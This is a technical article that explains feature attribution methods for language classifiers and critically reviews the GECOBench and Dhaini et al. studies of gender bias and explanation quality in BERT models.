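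φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. In the capped classifier, "kitchen" adds 0.4 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives after "she", so its score is 0.2. "She" adds 1 or 0.6, which averages to 0.8.

Calculating exact Shapley values for a text of d words requires 2ᵈ versions of the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, or one long sentence. KernelSHAP instead fits the same type of formula as LIME to a sample of the versions. It weights each version containing k of the d words by (d − 1) / [C(d,k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. With these weights, a fit to all the versions would return the exact Shapley values.

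| Method | "She", no cap | "Kitchen", no cap | "She", capped | "Kitchen", capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| SHAP, missing words count as zero | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row is correct by its own method's definition. Four of the five methods agree on the linear classifier, but they disagree once a single cap is added. BERT is nonlinear in every layer. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

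### Choices inside each method

Before computing any scores, a developer has to choose which output to explain. The two usual candidates are the log-odds f and the probability p. Their gradients are related by

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For saliency and input times gradient, the factor p(1 − p) multiplies every word's score by the same amount, so each word's share of the total doesn't change. In integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path and gives the most weight to the steps where the classifier is least certain.

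Bastings, Ebert and colleagues measured the effect of this and other choices on BERT in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They inserted made-up tokens into English film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those tokens determine the label. BERT then classified such texts almost perfectly, while a BERT trained without the tokens scored 50 per cent, so the first model must have relied on them. The researchers then measured what share of the decisive tokens each method ranked at the top. The table averages their nine tests, each run on a single trained model. Integrated gradients explains the log-odds unless otherwise noted.

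| Method and setting | Share of decisive tokens at the top |
|---|---|
| Saliency, length of the gradient | 0.98 |
| Saliency, mean of the gradient's numbers | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.65 |
| The same, explaining the probability | 0.46 |
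| LIME, 3,000 copies, mask token for removed words | 0.78 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token for removed words | 0.83 |

Saliency was useless in the small example but does well in the first row, because BERT's attention layers make the gradient differ from token to token. The test also favors saliency because the inserted tokens fully determine the label. A method that finds such tokens may still miss a word like "kitchen", which shifts the result only slightly. Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length probably does badly because the positive and negative values cancel out.

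#### The baseline

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients did no better than plain input times gradient. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size right after the embedding step, so the layers above can receive almost the same input even when the vector has shrunk halfway to zero. The path from the input to the baseline would then remove very little information until it had nearly reached zero.

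The alternatives are the padding token, which fills unused positions when texts of different lengths are processed together, and the mask token, which stands in for hidden words during pre-training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) favours the mask token because the padding token's vector is untrained and could by chance lie close to those of some words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also chooses the mask token but suggests that training may have changed the padding vector. Its measurements are more useful than either argument. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero, and with 50 baseline tokens the model's output was 0.08 for mask tokens and 0.69 for padding tokens. With a single token, the outputs were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40.

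*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a mask means "no information at this position" only for a model trained to fill masks. Such models include BERT, ModernBERT and EuroBERT, but ModernELECTRA may not qualify because it mainly learns to detect replaced words.

In a gender audit, BERT's mask token may not be a neutral baseline, because pre-training rewards the model for guessing "she" or "he" from the words around a blank. The small classifier shows the effect of a biased baseline. The table gives the share of total attribution that "kitchen" receives, using absolute values.

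| Baseline vector for each word | Female sentence | Male sentence |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 29% | 29% |
| (0.3, 0) | 13% | 7% |
| (−0.2, 0) | 33% | 43% |

All three rows use the same classifier and sentences. A baseline of (0.4, 0) would hide the association completely. An auditor should therefore run a baseline through the classifier before using it, to check that it favours neither gender. A neutral result is near 0 on the log-odds scale but near 0.5 on the probability scale, where 0 means complete confidence in the other label.

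LIME and SHAP also require choosing what replaces a removed word. Fine-tuned models have rarely been trained on heavily masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that fine-tuning can make a model forget the mask token. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with random masking in half of each batch, and methods that mask words became consistently more faithful. An auditor could do this with a new classifier, but it would not help explain one already in use.

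SHAP can also replace hidden words with words that fit the context, but in a bias audit the program that chooses the replacements can introduce a stereotype that the classifier does not have. In the corrected classifier, for example, "kitchen" is (0, 0.9) and has no effect. If the program puts "she" next to "kitchen" 70 per cent of the time and "he" otherwise, the average output with the pronoun hidden is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it chooses "she" and "he" equally often when "kitchen" is hidden too, SHAP gives "kitchen" 0.2 and "she" 0.8.

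#### Signs and word pieces

In the male sentence, "he" scores −1 and "kitchen" scores 0.4. The signs show that "kitchen" pushes toward "female" in both sentences, which is what an auditor needs to know. Taking absolute values gives "kitchen" 29 per cent of the total in both sentences but hides the direction. Some displays keep only the words that support the predicted label. "Kitchen" then gets 29 per cent in the female sentence and nothing in the male one, although the classifier treats it identically in both. Madsen and colleagues found that papers often do not specify which version they used, so readers have to check the code.

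Combining the scores of word pieces into one score per word requires a similar decision. *GECOBench* first scales the scores in a sentence so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and then adds up the scores of each word's pieces. If BERT splits "dishwasher" into two pieces that score 0.3 and −0.3, adding them with their signs gives 0, while dropping the signs first gives 0.6. Adding unsigned scores also favours words with many pieces. BERT tends to split rare names into several pieces, so a rare name could look more important than a common one just because it is split. Comparing the sum with the average per piece would reveal this.

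### Faithful to the model or correct about the task

In the original linear classifier, removing "kitchen" from the female sentence lowers the result by 0.4, from 1.4 to 1.0, which is exactly the score that input times gradient assigns to the word. The score is faithful, meaning it reflects what the classifier relied on. But if the task data contain a male version of every female sentence, "kitchen" does not help predict the label.

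Data-centric correctness requires an attribution to highlight only words that are statistically related to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposed this definition of importance, and *GECOBench* applies it to text. The score of 0.4 is wrong by this standard, so an attribution can meet one of the two standards and fail the other.

| Version of the classifier | Attribution gives "kitchen" a share | Attribution gives everything to the pronoun |
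|---|---|---|
| "Kitchen" is (0.4, 0.9) | Faithful, wrong about the task | Unfaithful, right about the task |
| "Kitchen" is (0, 0.9) | Unfaithful, wrong about the task | Faithful, right about the task |

The top left cell is the useful one for finding residual bias. There, the attribution is wrong about the task because the classifier is, so the error accurately reflects the association in the weights. An attribution in the cell below looks identical on screen but doesn't reflect a real association in the weights.

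*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues for the data-centric standard. People use attributions to judge whether a model is sound, to discover what predicts a disease or to decide what to change, and all of these uses assume that the highlighted inputs are related to the outcome. The standard is also testable, because a researcher who builds a dataset knows which words determine the label and can compute, for example, the share of the attribution that falls on them.

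An attribution method can satisfy data-centric correctness without examining the model. *GECOBench* includes such a method for comparison, which scores words by how their presence varies with the label in the data. It gives the same scores for a biased classifier and a fair one, so even a perfect result would not show an auditor whether the model is biased. Departures from data-centric correctness are informative about a model only when the method is also reasonably faithful to that model.

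The standard also assesses each word separately, a limitation that *GECOBench* acknowledges. In some of the tests by Bastings and colleagues, the order of two inserted tokens determined the label. Each token appeared equally often with both labels, so neither was related to the label on its own. The data-centric definition would therefore classify both as unimportant.

Faithfulness avoids these problems because it concerns the model directly, but it is hard to measure in a real network. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two common tests. One removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the predicted probability falls. The other keeps only those words and checks whether they are enough for the prediction. Both produce broken sentences unlike the training data, so the probability may fall because the text is strange. Dhaini and colleagues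 therefore also used softer versions, which mask part of each token's vector in proportion to its score.

### Suppressor variables

A more basic objection is that even a perfectly faithful score can mislead, because a model may use a word to cancel noise in another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal case. One input is the correct answer plus noise, and a second input is the noise alone. The second input is unrelated to the answer, but subtracting it from the first leaves the answer exactly. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), so the second input, called a suppressor variable, gets a weight of the same size as the first.

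The small classifier can do the same. If "kitchen" stays at (0.4, 0.9) and the weights change from (1, 0) to (1, −4/9), the second number contributes −0.4, which cancels the stereotype's 0.4, and the two sentences get 1 and −1. Input times gradient correctly gives "kitchen" 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. But if the software drops the signs before adding up the vector's numbers, "kitchen" gets 0.8 out of 1.8, or 44 per cent, although removing the word would change nothing.

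Summing with signs no longer solves the problem when two words cancel each other. Suppose "kitchen" is (0.4, 0), "stove" is (0, 0.9), and the two always appear together. "Kitchen" adds 0.4 and "stove" subtracts 0.4, so the predictions are free of the stereotype, yet each word gets 22 per cent of the unsigned attribution. A removal test would confirm both scores, because deleting either word changes the result. An auditor might therefore report two biased words even though the classifier has learned to cancel the bias. However, if a text mentions a kitchen but no stove, the stereotype returns.

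Haufe and colleagues point out that when a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex, it may be using the attribute to predict job performance or to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs. The first use could be discrimination, and the second could be an attempt to prevent it. A fairness audit needs information about the data as well as the model to distinguish them.

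Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores that several methods give on a noisier version of their problem. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score, and the suppressor's weight could be more than twice that of the informative input. (The squared terms in their printed formula for integrated gradients seem to be a mistake. For a linear model, the score is the weight times the difference between the input and the baseline, which is still non-zero unless the two are equal.) Some methods that also draw on the data gave the suppressor a score of zero, including one that scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlations still gave the suppressor a non-zero score, so using them is not enough by itself. The analysis covers a linear classifier with two inputs, so it shows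 that the problem can arise but not how often it does in BERT.

### Limits that apply to whole families of methods

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. When an auditor uses such scores to decide whether a model reacts to small changes in a feature, no rule based only on the scores is reliably better than guessing across all models in a class as flexible as neural networks.

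The capped classifier shows why. Integrated gradients gives "kitchen" a score of 0.29, but slightly changing the word's vector leaves the output at 1. A complete method has to divide up the whole difference in output between the baseline and the text, so its scores reflect the model's behavior between the two as well as near the text. The plain gradient is zero here, which correctly indicates that a slight change has no effect. The theorem describes the worst case over all models, and the accompanying experiments use tables and images, so we can't tell from them how often the scores mislead in a fine-tuned BERT. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which is why the version without a cap caused no trouble.

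Attention creates another difficulty. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) studied transformers, the family of networks to which BERT belongs. They proved that a single-layer transformer without position information cannot represent a model that adds up one score per token. An attention layer's weights sum to 1, so it averages tokens where an additive model would sum them. If a text consists of one word repeated, the average is the same for one copy and for ten, but the sum grows. They found the same mismatch in experiments with standard models.

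Averaging can distort a bias audit. If the small classifier averages its vectors, "she" with "kitchen" scores 0.7 and "he" with "kitchen" scores −0.3. With an empty text scored as 0, SHAP gives "kitchen" 0.05 in the female sentence and 0.55 in the male one, or 7 and 39 per cent of the total absolute attribution, even though the word's vector is the same in both. In the female sentence, "kitchen" leans female but also dilutes the stronger "she", so the two effects nearly cancel. In the male sentence, it dilutes "he" instead, so both effects push the score toward "female". Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, one for its own effect and one for how much weight it takes from the other tokens.

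Retraining can also change feature rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order. For example, "she" and "her" often occur together, so one training run may rely more on "she" and the next more on "her". Averaging over 25 or more models made the rankings stable in their framework, but left interchangeable features tied. Their results concern rankings over a whole dataset, mostly for decision-tree models on tabular data, so 25 may not be the right number for BERT, but there is still a risk of reporting one training run as a property of the method.

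Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a precise question and then querying the model repeatedly. To learn whether "kitchen" pushes a classifier toward "female", an auditor can replace it with "garage", "office" and many other places in several hundred sentences and record the change in log-odds. In the original linear classifier, replacing it with a neutral word lowers the result by 0.4 in both the female and the male sentence. In a real model, the replacement words have associations of their own, so one substitute is not enough. This procedure needs no baseline vector and no rule for dividing credit, but the auditor has to suspect "kitchen" first, and can use an attribution to find such words.

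## Testing attributions on sentences that differ only in gender

An auditor who swaps one word at a time has to guess which words to suspect. *GECOBench*, published in January 2026, avoids this with GECO, a dataset in which the words that determine the label are known in advance. This makes it possible to measure how much of an attribution falls on other words, and whether that amount depends on which parts of BERT the training changed.

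### From plot summaries to matched sentences

The sentences in GECO come from Wikipedia's plot summaries of the 100 most popular books on Project Gutenberg, an archive of free e-books. The researchers chose classic novels because their plots were likely to follow historical gender norms. If a model links kitchens with women, for example, the link can only be detected on sentences that mention a kitchen or something similar. Plots that follow these norms therefore make an effect easier to detect, but its size may be different in ordinary text.

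Software split the summaries into more than 19,500 sentences. The researchers kept those of at most 30 tokens with a human subject and a main verb in the third person singular. They tried using GPT-4 to label the gendered words, but its labels were inconsistent, so four annotators labeled them by hand. All four reviewed every sentence, but the researchers did not measure agreement between them.

This left 1,610 base sentences. The annotators wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, once changing only the words that refer to the subject and once changing every gendered word.

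| Version | Only the subject's words altered | All gendered words altered |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her aunt. | She touches the heart of her aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his aunt. | He touches the heart of his uncle. |
| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their aunt. | They touch the heart of their parent's sibling. |

Each of the two datasets has 4,830 sentences, 3,864 for training and 966 for testing. The subject-only task is harder because "aunt" stays in the male version, so the classifier has to identify whose gender determines the label.

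### Why only the altered words should score

Unaltered words such as "heart" occur equally often in the female, male and non-binary sentences, so they can't help predict the label. "He" at the start of a sentence is enough to determine it. Under data-centric correctness, any attribution score on "heart" is therefore an error, even if the classifier relied on the word.

The rule has two exceptions that *GECOBench* does not discuss. The first is the verb in the non-binary versions. Every base sentence has a singular verb such as "touches", so the form "touch" identifies the non-binary label as reliably as "they" does. *GECOBench* describes every word that isn't gender-related as uninformative, which is not true of these verbs.

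Sentences in the subject-only data can also contain pronouns for other characters. In "He thinks that she is ill", the annotators leave "she" unchanged, so any attribution score on it counts as an error. But "she" is more common in female versions than in male ones, and a classifier could learn to react to it wherever it appears. Some of the errors on this dataset may therefore come from confusing two people rather than from stereotypes.

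To check the balance, the researchers counted how often gendered words appeared in the same sentence as other words, and calculated each version's share of the total. Perfect balance would give each version one third. The all-words data matched this to two decimal places. In the subject-only data, the shares were 0.33 for female, 0.36 for male and 0.30 for non-binary sentences. The researchers attributed this imbalance to labelling errors and the gendered words they had left unchanged.

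This check is weaker than the design it is meant to confirm. It adds up all words, so the shares could be equal even if "kitchen" occurred only with women and "garage" only with men. The matched versions rule that out, because every female sentence containing "kitchen" has a male version that also contains it.

### Mass accuracy, worked on four words

Mass accuracy is the share of an attribution that falls on the altered words:

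MA = Σ sⱼhⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score of word j, scaled so that all scores are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and hⱼ is 1 if word j is one of the altered words and 0 otherwise. The study's code repository includes the sentence "Paul loves his dog", in which "Paul" and "his" count as correct. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Paul | loves | his | dog | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
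| Untouched BERT | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned model A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned model B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Model B ignores "his" without losing accuracy. The researchers wanted this, because either word is enough to identify the label and a classifier may use just one.

Relative mass accuracy is a model's mass accuracy divided by that of a baseline, here BERT before any fine-tuning. For models A and B it is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. The researchers use this ratio to define explanation bias. A larger improvement over the baseline's attributions is supposed to mean that training removed more of the original bias.

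Random scores would also average 0.50 here, since two of the four words are correct. In a 20-word sentence, random scores average 0.10 if the annotators altered two words and 0.20 if they altered four. Raw mass accuracy will therefore tend to be lower on the subject-only data than on the all-words data, even if the attributions are equally good.

The measure also does not account for where the misplaced attribution went. Giving 0.20 to a full stop lowers the score as much as giving 0.20 to "kitchen", but only the second suggests a stereotype. This matters in practice because, in the one sentence that the researchers print in full, several methods gave some weight to every token, including the full stop. A low score therefore shows that an attribution is spread too widely, but does not by itself show gender bias. The researchers have released all their attributions, so anyone could test for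 that bias by checking whether words like "kitchen" receive more of the misplaced attribution than neutral words do.

### Six models

The researchers divided BERT into its embedding, attention and classification layers, and trained different combinations of the three. In the table, "retrained" parts started from random weights and "fine-tuned" parts started from the pre-trained weights. The last two columns show the mean accuracy on the test sentences over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

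| Model | Embedding layer | Attention layers | Classification layer | All words | Subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | frozen | frozen | frozen | 65.2 ± 0.0 | 56.6 ± 0.0 |
| Classifier only | frozen | frozen | retrained | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 90.2 ± 0.4 |
| Embeddings retrained | retrained | frozen | retrained | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.2 |
| Embeddings fine-tuned | fine-tuned | frozen | retrained | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 97.4 ± 0.3 |
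| Embeddings and attention fine-tuned | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | retrained | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.2 |
| One-layer model | retrained | retrained | retrained | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 85.1 ± 14.6 |

The one-layer model is a separate, much smaller network than BERT, with a single attention layer and 64 numbers per token instead of 768. It was trained only on GECO, so the researchers use it as a reference point that cannot contain associations from a pre-training corpus. Its spread of 14.6 points on the subject-only data suggests that training sometimes failed. For example, four runs at about 92 per cent and one below 60 would produce that spread.

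The study's argument depends on the models being equally accurate, because otherwise better attributions might only mean that a model had learned the task better. On the all-words data, the four trained versions of BERT are close, with accuracies from 98.7 to 99.8 per cent. In 966 sentences, the classifier-only model makes about 13 mistakes and the best model makes two. On the subject-only data, accuracies range from 90.2 to 98.8 per cent, or from about 95 mistakes to 12. Only the all-words data therefore allows attributions to be compared at roughly equal accuracy.

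### Which attribution methods came closest

The researchers tested eight methods at their default settings. Five of these were described earlier: saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values.

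They added two reference methods that never look at the classifier. One assigns random scores. The other, which they call Pattern Variant, gives each word its covariance with the label across the dataset. Suppose "she" occurs in 40 per cent of female sentences and no male ones, and the label is 1 for female and −1 for male. With equal numbers of both, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. "Kitchen" occurs equally often in both, so its two halves cancel and it gets zero. (The study used word weights that also reflect how rare a word is, but the principle is the same.)

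The covariance method had the highest mass accuracy for every version of BERT, as expected, because the data were built so that single words predict the label. Among the real attribution methods, integrated gradients was consistently the furthest above random scores, followed closely by LIME and Gradient SHAP. Most methods scored below 0.25 on the subject-only data and often above it on the all-words data. The number of altered words could largely explain this difference.

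An earlier version of *GECOBench*, submitted to a conference in 2024, says more directly that the other five methods did about as well as random scores, or only slightly better, on the subject-only data. It also describes a processing step that may have worsened the results for some of them. The researchers added up the numbers in each token's attribution vector before dropping the sign, so positive and negative values could cancel out, as they probably did when Bastings and colleagues averaged a gradient's numbers.

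For the one-layer model, input times gradient came very close to the covariance method and did better than any other real method. The paper contrasts this with BERT and stresses that the small model has no pre-training bias. But the small model also has one attention layer where BERT has 12, and an output is easier to trace back to a word when the network mixes its tokens less. The comparison changes size, depth and pre-training at once, so it can't isolate the effect of pre-training.

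The researchers also show the scores for one female sentence. Many methods correctly gave most of the attribution to "she", but the scores varied a good deal between the trained models. For example, input times gradient gave a high score to "she" when the researchers retrained the embeddings, but to the name "Bella" when they fine-tuned both embeddings and attention.

### What updating the embeddings did

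Attributions were most correct when training changed the embedding layer. On the all-words data, both models with only the embedding and classification layers trained had more correct attributions than the model with only the classification layer trained. The researchers conclude that the embedding layer contains much of BERT's gender bias and passes it on to the attributions. They report no statistical test of the differences between the trained models.

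On the same data, these two models also beat the one with fine-tuned embeddings and attention. This result fits poorly with the study's more general claim that attributions improve with the number of layers trained. If training on balanced sentences removes bias from the layers it updates, the model with every layer trained should have done best.

The training settings may explain this. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was 2,000 times higher for the model with fine-tuned embeddings (0.01) than for the one in which attention was also fine-tuned (0.000005). The researchers chose each rate separately so that every model would reach a similar accuracy.

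With 3,864 training sentences in batches of 32, twenty passes take about 2,400 steps. Under Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step at most. The limits on its total movement are then

2,400 × 0.01 = 24

2,400 × 0.000005 = 0.012

Most values in BERT's embedding table have a magnitude of a few hundredths, so fine-tuning could completely overwrite the first model's rows for common words but only slightly change the second's. The table of models lists both as "fine-tuned", but the second may have kept most of its original embeddings.

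Seen this way, the ranking on the all-words data follows how much the embeddings changed rather than how many layers the developer trained. That fits the researchers' view of the embedding layer better than their claim about the number of layers. It doesn't show that the change removed a stereotype, because large changes to the embeddings could make attributions more correct for other reasons, which the next section covers. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune all the layers at several learning rates and record how far the embeddings moved and how mass accuracy changed.

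The 2024 version was also more cautious. It reported the same ranking on the all-words data but said a reliable trend across the training variants was hard to see when both datasets were considered. The 2026 article describes a consistent pattern across both datasets, based on relative mass accuracy. Dividing by a common baseline can't have created that pattern. If two models score 0.80 and 0.60 and the baseline scores 0.50, the ratios are 1.6 and 1.2, and the first is still a third higher than the second. The change must come from the new models and data, or from how the researchers read their plots.

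### The untouched model and the number of classes

The baseline affects the size of the ratios, but it is the least documented part of the study. Pre-trained BERT has no layer for classifying gender, and the researchers don't explain how they got labels from it. A classification layer with random weights would normally give a different accuracy in each run, but the reported spread is zero. The researchers may have fixed one set of random weights, or they may have used BERT's own layer for predicting hidden words. If they used BERT's own layer, the attributions for the baseline would explain a different kind of output from those for the trained models.

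Whatever the procedure, the untouched model is poor at the task. The article reports an accuracy above or close to 80 per cent for all its models, but this one reached 65.2 and 56.6 per cent. A model that doesn't yet classify by pronouns is unlikely to give them most of its attribution. When a trained model scores 1.6 times as high, part of the increase comes from learning the task, and the ratio doesn't separate this part from any loss of bias. Using the classifier-only model as the baseline would help, at least on the all-words data, where it is almost as accurate as the others.

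The choice of sentences could also distort the ratio. In the 2024 version and the code repository, the researchers scored attributions only for sentences the model classified correctly. If they kept this rule, the untouched model's average covers about 65 or 57 per cent of the test sentences, while the other BERT models' averages cover 90 per cent or more. In the 2024 version, mass accuracy fell for every method when the researchers included the misclassified sentences, so leaving them out probably raises the untouched model's score the most and makes the ratios too small.

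Even the number of labels is uncertain. The article describes three, but its formal task definition allows only two. The code repository and the supplement's file description also list only female and male sentences, 2,576 for training and 644 for testing.

If accuracy is the share of correct answers, the models in the table classified all three versions. An accuracy of 56.6 per cent matches 547 correct answers out of 966. It is not possible with 644, because 364 correct answers give 56.5 per cent and 365 give 56.7.

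The covariance method suits two labels better than three. With three equally common labels coded −1, 0 and 1, the average is 0, so a word that occurs only in the middle group has zero covariance with the label. The method would then give that group's pronouns a score of zero, and it could hardly serve as the upper limit the researchers consider it to be. They may have calculated it on female and male sentences alone, or separately for each label. Anyone who reruns the benchmark should settle this first, because it also determines whether the verb endings matter.

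### Comparing female with male sentences

Neither mass accuracy nor the ratio compares the two genders. Suppose one model's attributions score 0.90 on male sentences and 0.50 on female ones, while another model's score 0.70 on both. Both models average 0.70, so with the same baseline they have the same relative mass accuracy, even though the first model's attributions are much less accurate on female sentences. "Explanation bias" in this study therefore means a general loss of correctness that the researchers ascribe to pre-training. Worse explanations for one group would instead be explanation disparity.

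The 2026 article and its supplement don't split results by gender, but the 2024 version does for models that classified only female and male sentences. This table shows the 2024 figures for the all-words data. The last column is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities a model assigned to the correct label for the male and female versions of a sentence.

| Model (2024 version) | Male sentences recognised | Female sentences recognised | Average difference in probability |
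|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 100.0% | 98.4% | 1.78 |
| Embeddings retrained | 99.5% | 97.9% | 1.60 |
| Embeddings fine-tuned | 98.8% | 97.1% | 1.07 |
| Embeddings and attention fine-tuned | 99.8% | 99.0% | 0.17 |
| One-layer model | 97.5% | 93.9% | 0.81 |

All five models recognised male sentences slightly more often than female ones. The gap was widest, at about 12 sentences out of 322, in the one-layer model, which had no pre-training. Pre-training therefore can't have caused that gap, though its exact size means little because the model's accuracy varied between runs.

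The last column raises a bigger problem for the idea that mass accuracy reveals a model's gender bias. Of the five models, the one with fine-tuned embeddings and attention had the smallest difference between its predictions for the two versions of a sentence, about a tenth of the classifier-only model's. Yet its attributions were less correct than those of the two models that updated only the embeddings. The small difference could partly reflect confidence, because predictions can't differ much when a model gives nearly every correct label a probability close to 1. Still, an auditor who saw only the mass accuracies would rank these models differently from one who compared their predictions.

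The researchers also tested how BERT scored the sentences by putting its original layer for predicting hidden words back on top of the trained models. For the classifier-only model, this restores the original BERT exactly, because training had changed only the classifier. They found no strong difference between the scores of male and female sentences. BERT could still be biased, because averaging over many plots could hide opposite stereotypes, such as a higher score for one version in kitchen scenes and for the other in battle scenes. The study's evidence for a stereotype in the weights therefore comes mainly from earlier work on BERT and from the attributions, rather than from a direct measurement on these sentences.

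The 2024 version compared the attribution score of each altered word with that of its counterpart, such as "she" with "he". The differences were statistically significant for most methods and training variants. They were larger on the subject-only data and for methods whose mass accuracy varied a lot. A higher score for "he" than for "she" does not mean that the male explanation is better, because the rest of the female attribution might fall on "her", which is also correct. Splitting mass accuracy by gender would show whether explanations are better for one gender, and the released attributions make that possible. Dhaini and colleagues compared the two groups with other measures of quality and found significant differences in more than 80 per cent of runs, even for BERT models they had trained from scratch on GECO.

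## Deciding whether pre-training caused a skewed attribution

When Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT from random weights on GECO alone, its explanations still differed in quality between female and male sentences. This model had no pre-training corpus to inherit bias from, so something else must have caused the difference. This is the strongest evidence against blaming pre-training for skewed attributions.

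### A gender gap in most of the tests

Dhaini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, the much smaller TinyBERT, RoBERTa-large, the text generator GPT-2 and FairBERTa, whose developers altered its training text to reduce bias. They used the female and male sentences from both GECO datasets, plus two other datasets. One is for detecting stereotypes and has 1,675 sentence pairs written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly" and its male version. The other consists of short texts made from COMPAS, a set of US defendants' records used for predicting reoffending. They computed attributions with saliency, integrated gradients, versions of both multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP.

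They scored each explanation on seven measures. Two of them test whether the highlighted words matter to the model. If f is the probability of the correct label, x the text and r its highest-scoring words, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose the probability of "female" is 0.98 for "She prepares dinner in the kitchen", 0.60 without "She" and 0.95 for "She" alone. An explanation that ranks "She" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.38 (0.98 − 0.60) and a sufficiency of 0.03 (0.98 − 0.95). A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The study averages both measures over ten cut-offs for what counts as a high score, and also uses softer versions that mask parts of each word's vector.

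Sensitivity measures how much an explanation can shift when the input changes slightly. An algorithm searches for the small input change that shifts the attribution scores most, then divides the size of that shift by the size of the original scores. If the scores of two words go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), the sensitivity is 0.51.

The Gini index measures how concentrated an explanation is. With n words sorted from the lowest score to the highest, and sᵢ as each word's share of the total, it is

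1 − 2 × Σ sᵢ (n − i + 0.5)/n

This measure is 0 when all words score equally. It is 0.59 for the scores invented for the kitchen sentence at the start, where "She" has 0.55 and "kitchen" has 0.28. It would be 0.83 if one of that sentence's six words had the entire score. The seventh measure, sparsity, is the share of words that score at least 0.1.

For every combination of dataset, model, method and measure, Dhaini and colleagues trained the model five times and compared the female with the male sentences. Of the 5,040 comparisons, 72.4 per cent showed a statistically significant gap. In 54.8 per cent the gap was also considerable, meaning the group averages differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The rates below are calculated by adding up the counts in the study's tables, and come to slightly less than the published total.

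| Models | Data | Comparisons with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| All five, pre-trained | GECO | 83% |
| All five, pre-trained | COMPAS | 55% |
| All five, pre-trained | Stereotype sentences | 48% |
| BERT and GPT-2, trained from scratch | GECO | 83% |

On GECO, BERT had 343 gaps out of 420 both with and without pre-training. FairBERTa had 332, so its altered training text made little difference there. On the other two datasets, FairBERTa had fewer gaps than BERT (171 against 237 out of 420), but the two models differ in more than their training text.

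Gaps of this kind also occur outside language models, in models that have no pre-training corpus. Dhaini and colleagues cite studies by Dai and colleagues and by Balagopalan and colleagues, both from 2022, which compared explanation quality between groups using linear models and small neural networks on tabular data. In 2024, Mhasawade and colleagues examined possible causes, including small samples, complex models and differences between the training and test data.

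### Gaps between groups and loss of correctness

*GECOBench* measures a general loss of correctness in attributions, while Dhaini and colleagues measure explanation disparity between genders. Attributions can be equally wrong for both genders, so the gaps they found don't refute the claim that pre-training makes attributions less correct.

BERT trained from scratch on the balanced sentences in *GECOBench* also had asymmetries, which contradicts the paper's statement that any asymmetry remaining on those sentences can be traced to pre-training.

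The from-scratch result also does not rule out an effect of pre-training. A model trained from scratch might have a gap of 0.3 standard deviations from one cause, while a pre-trained model might have a gap of 0.8 from two causes. Each would count as one considerable gap. Detecting the difference would require comparing the sizes of the gaps, which is difficult here because they vary so much between runs.

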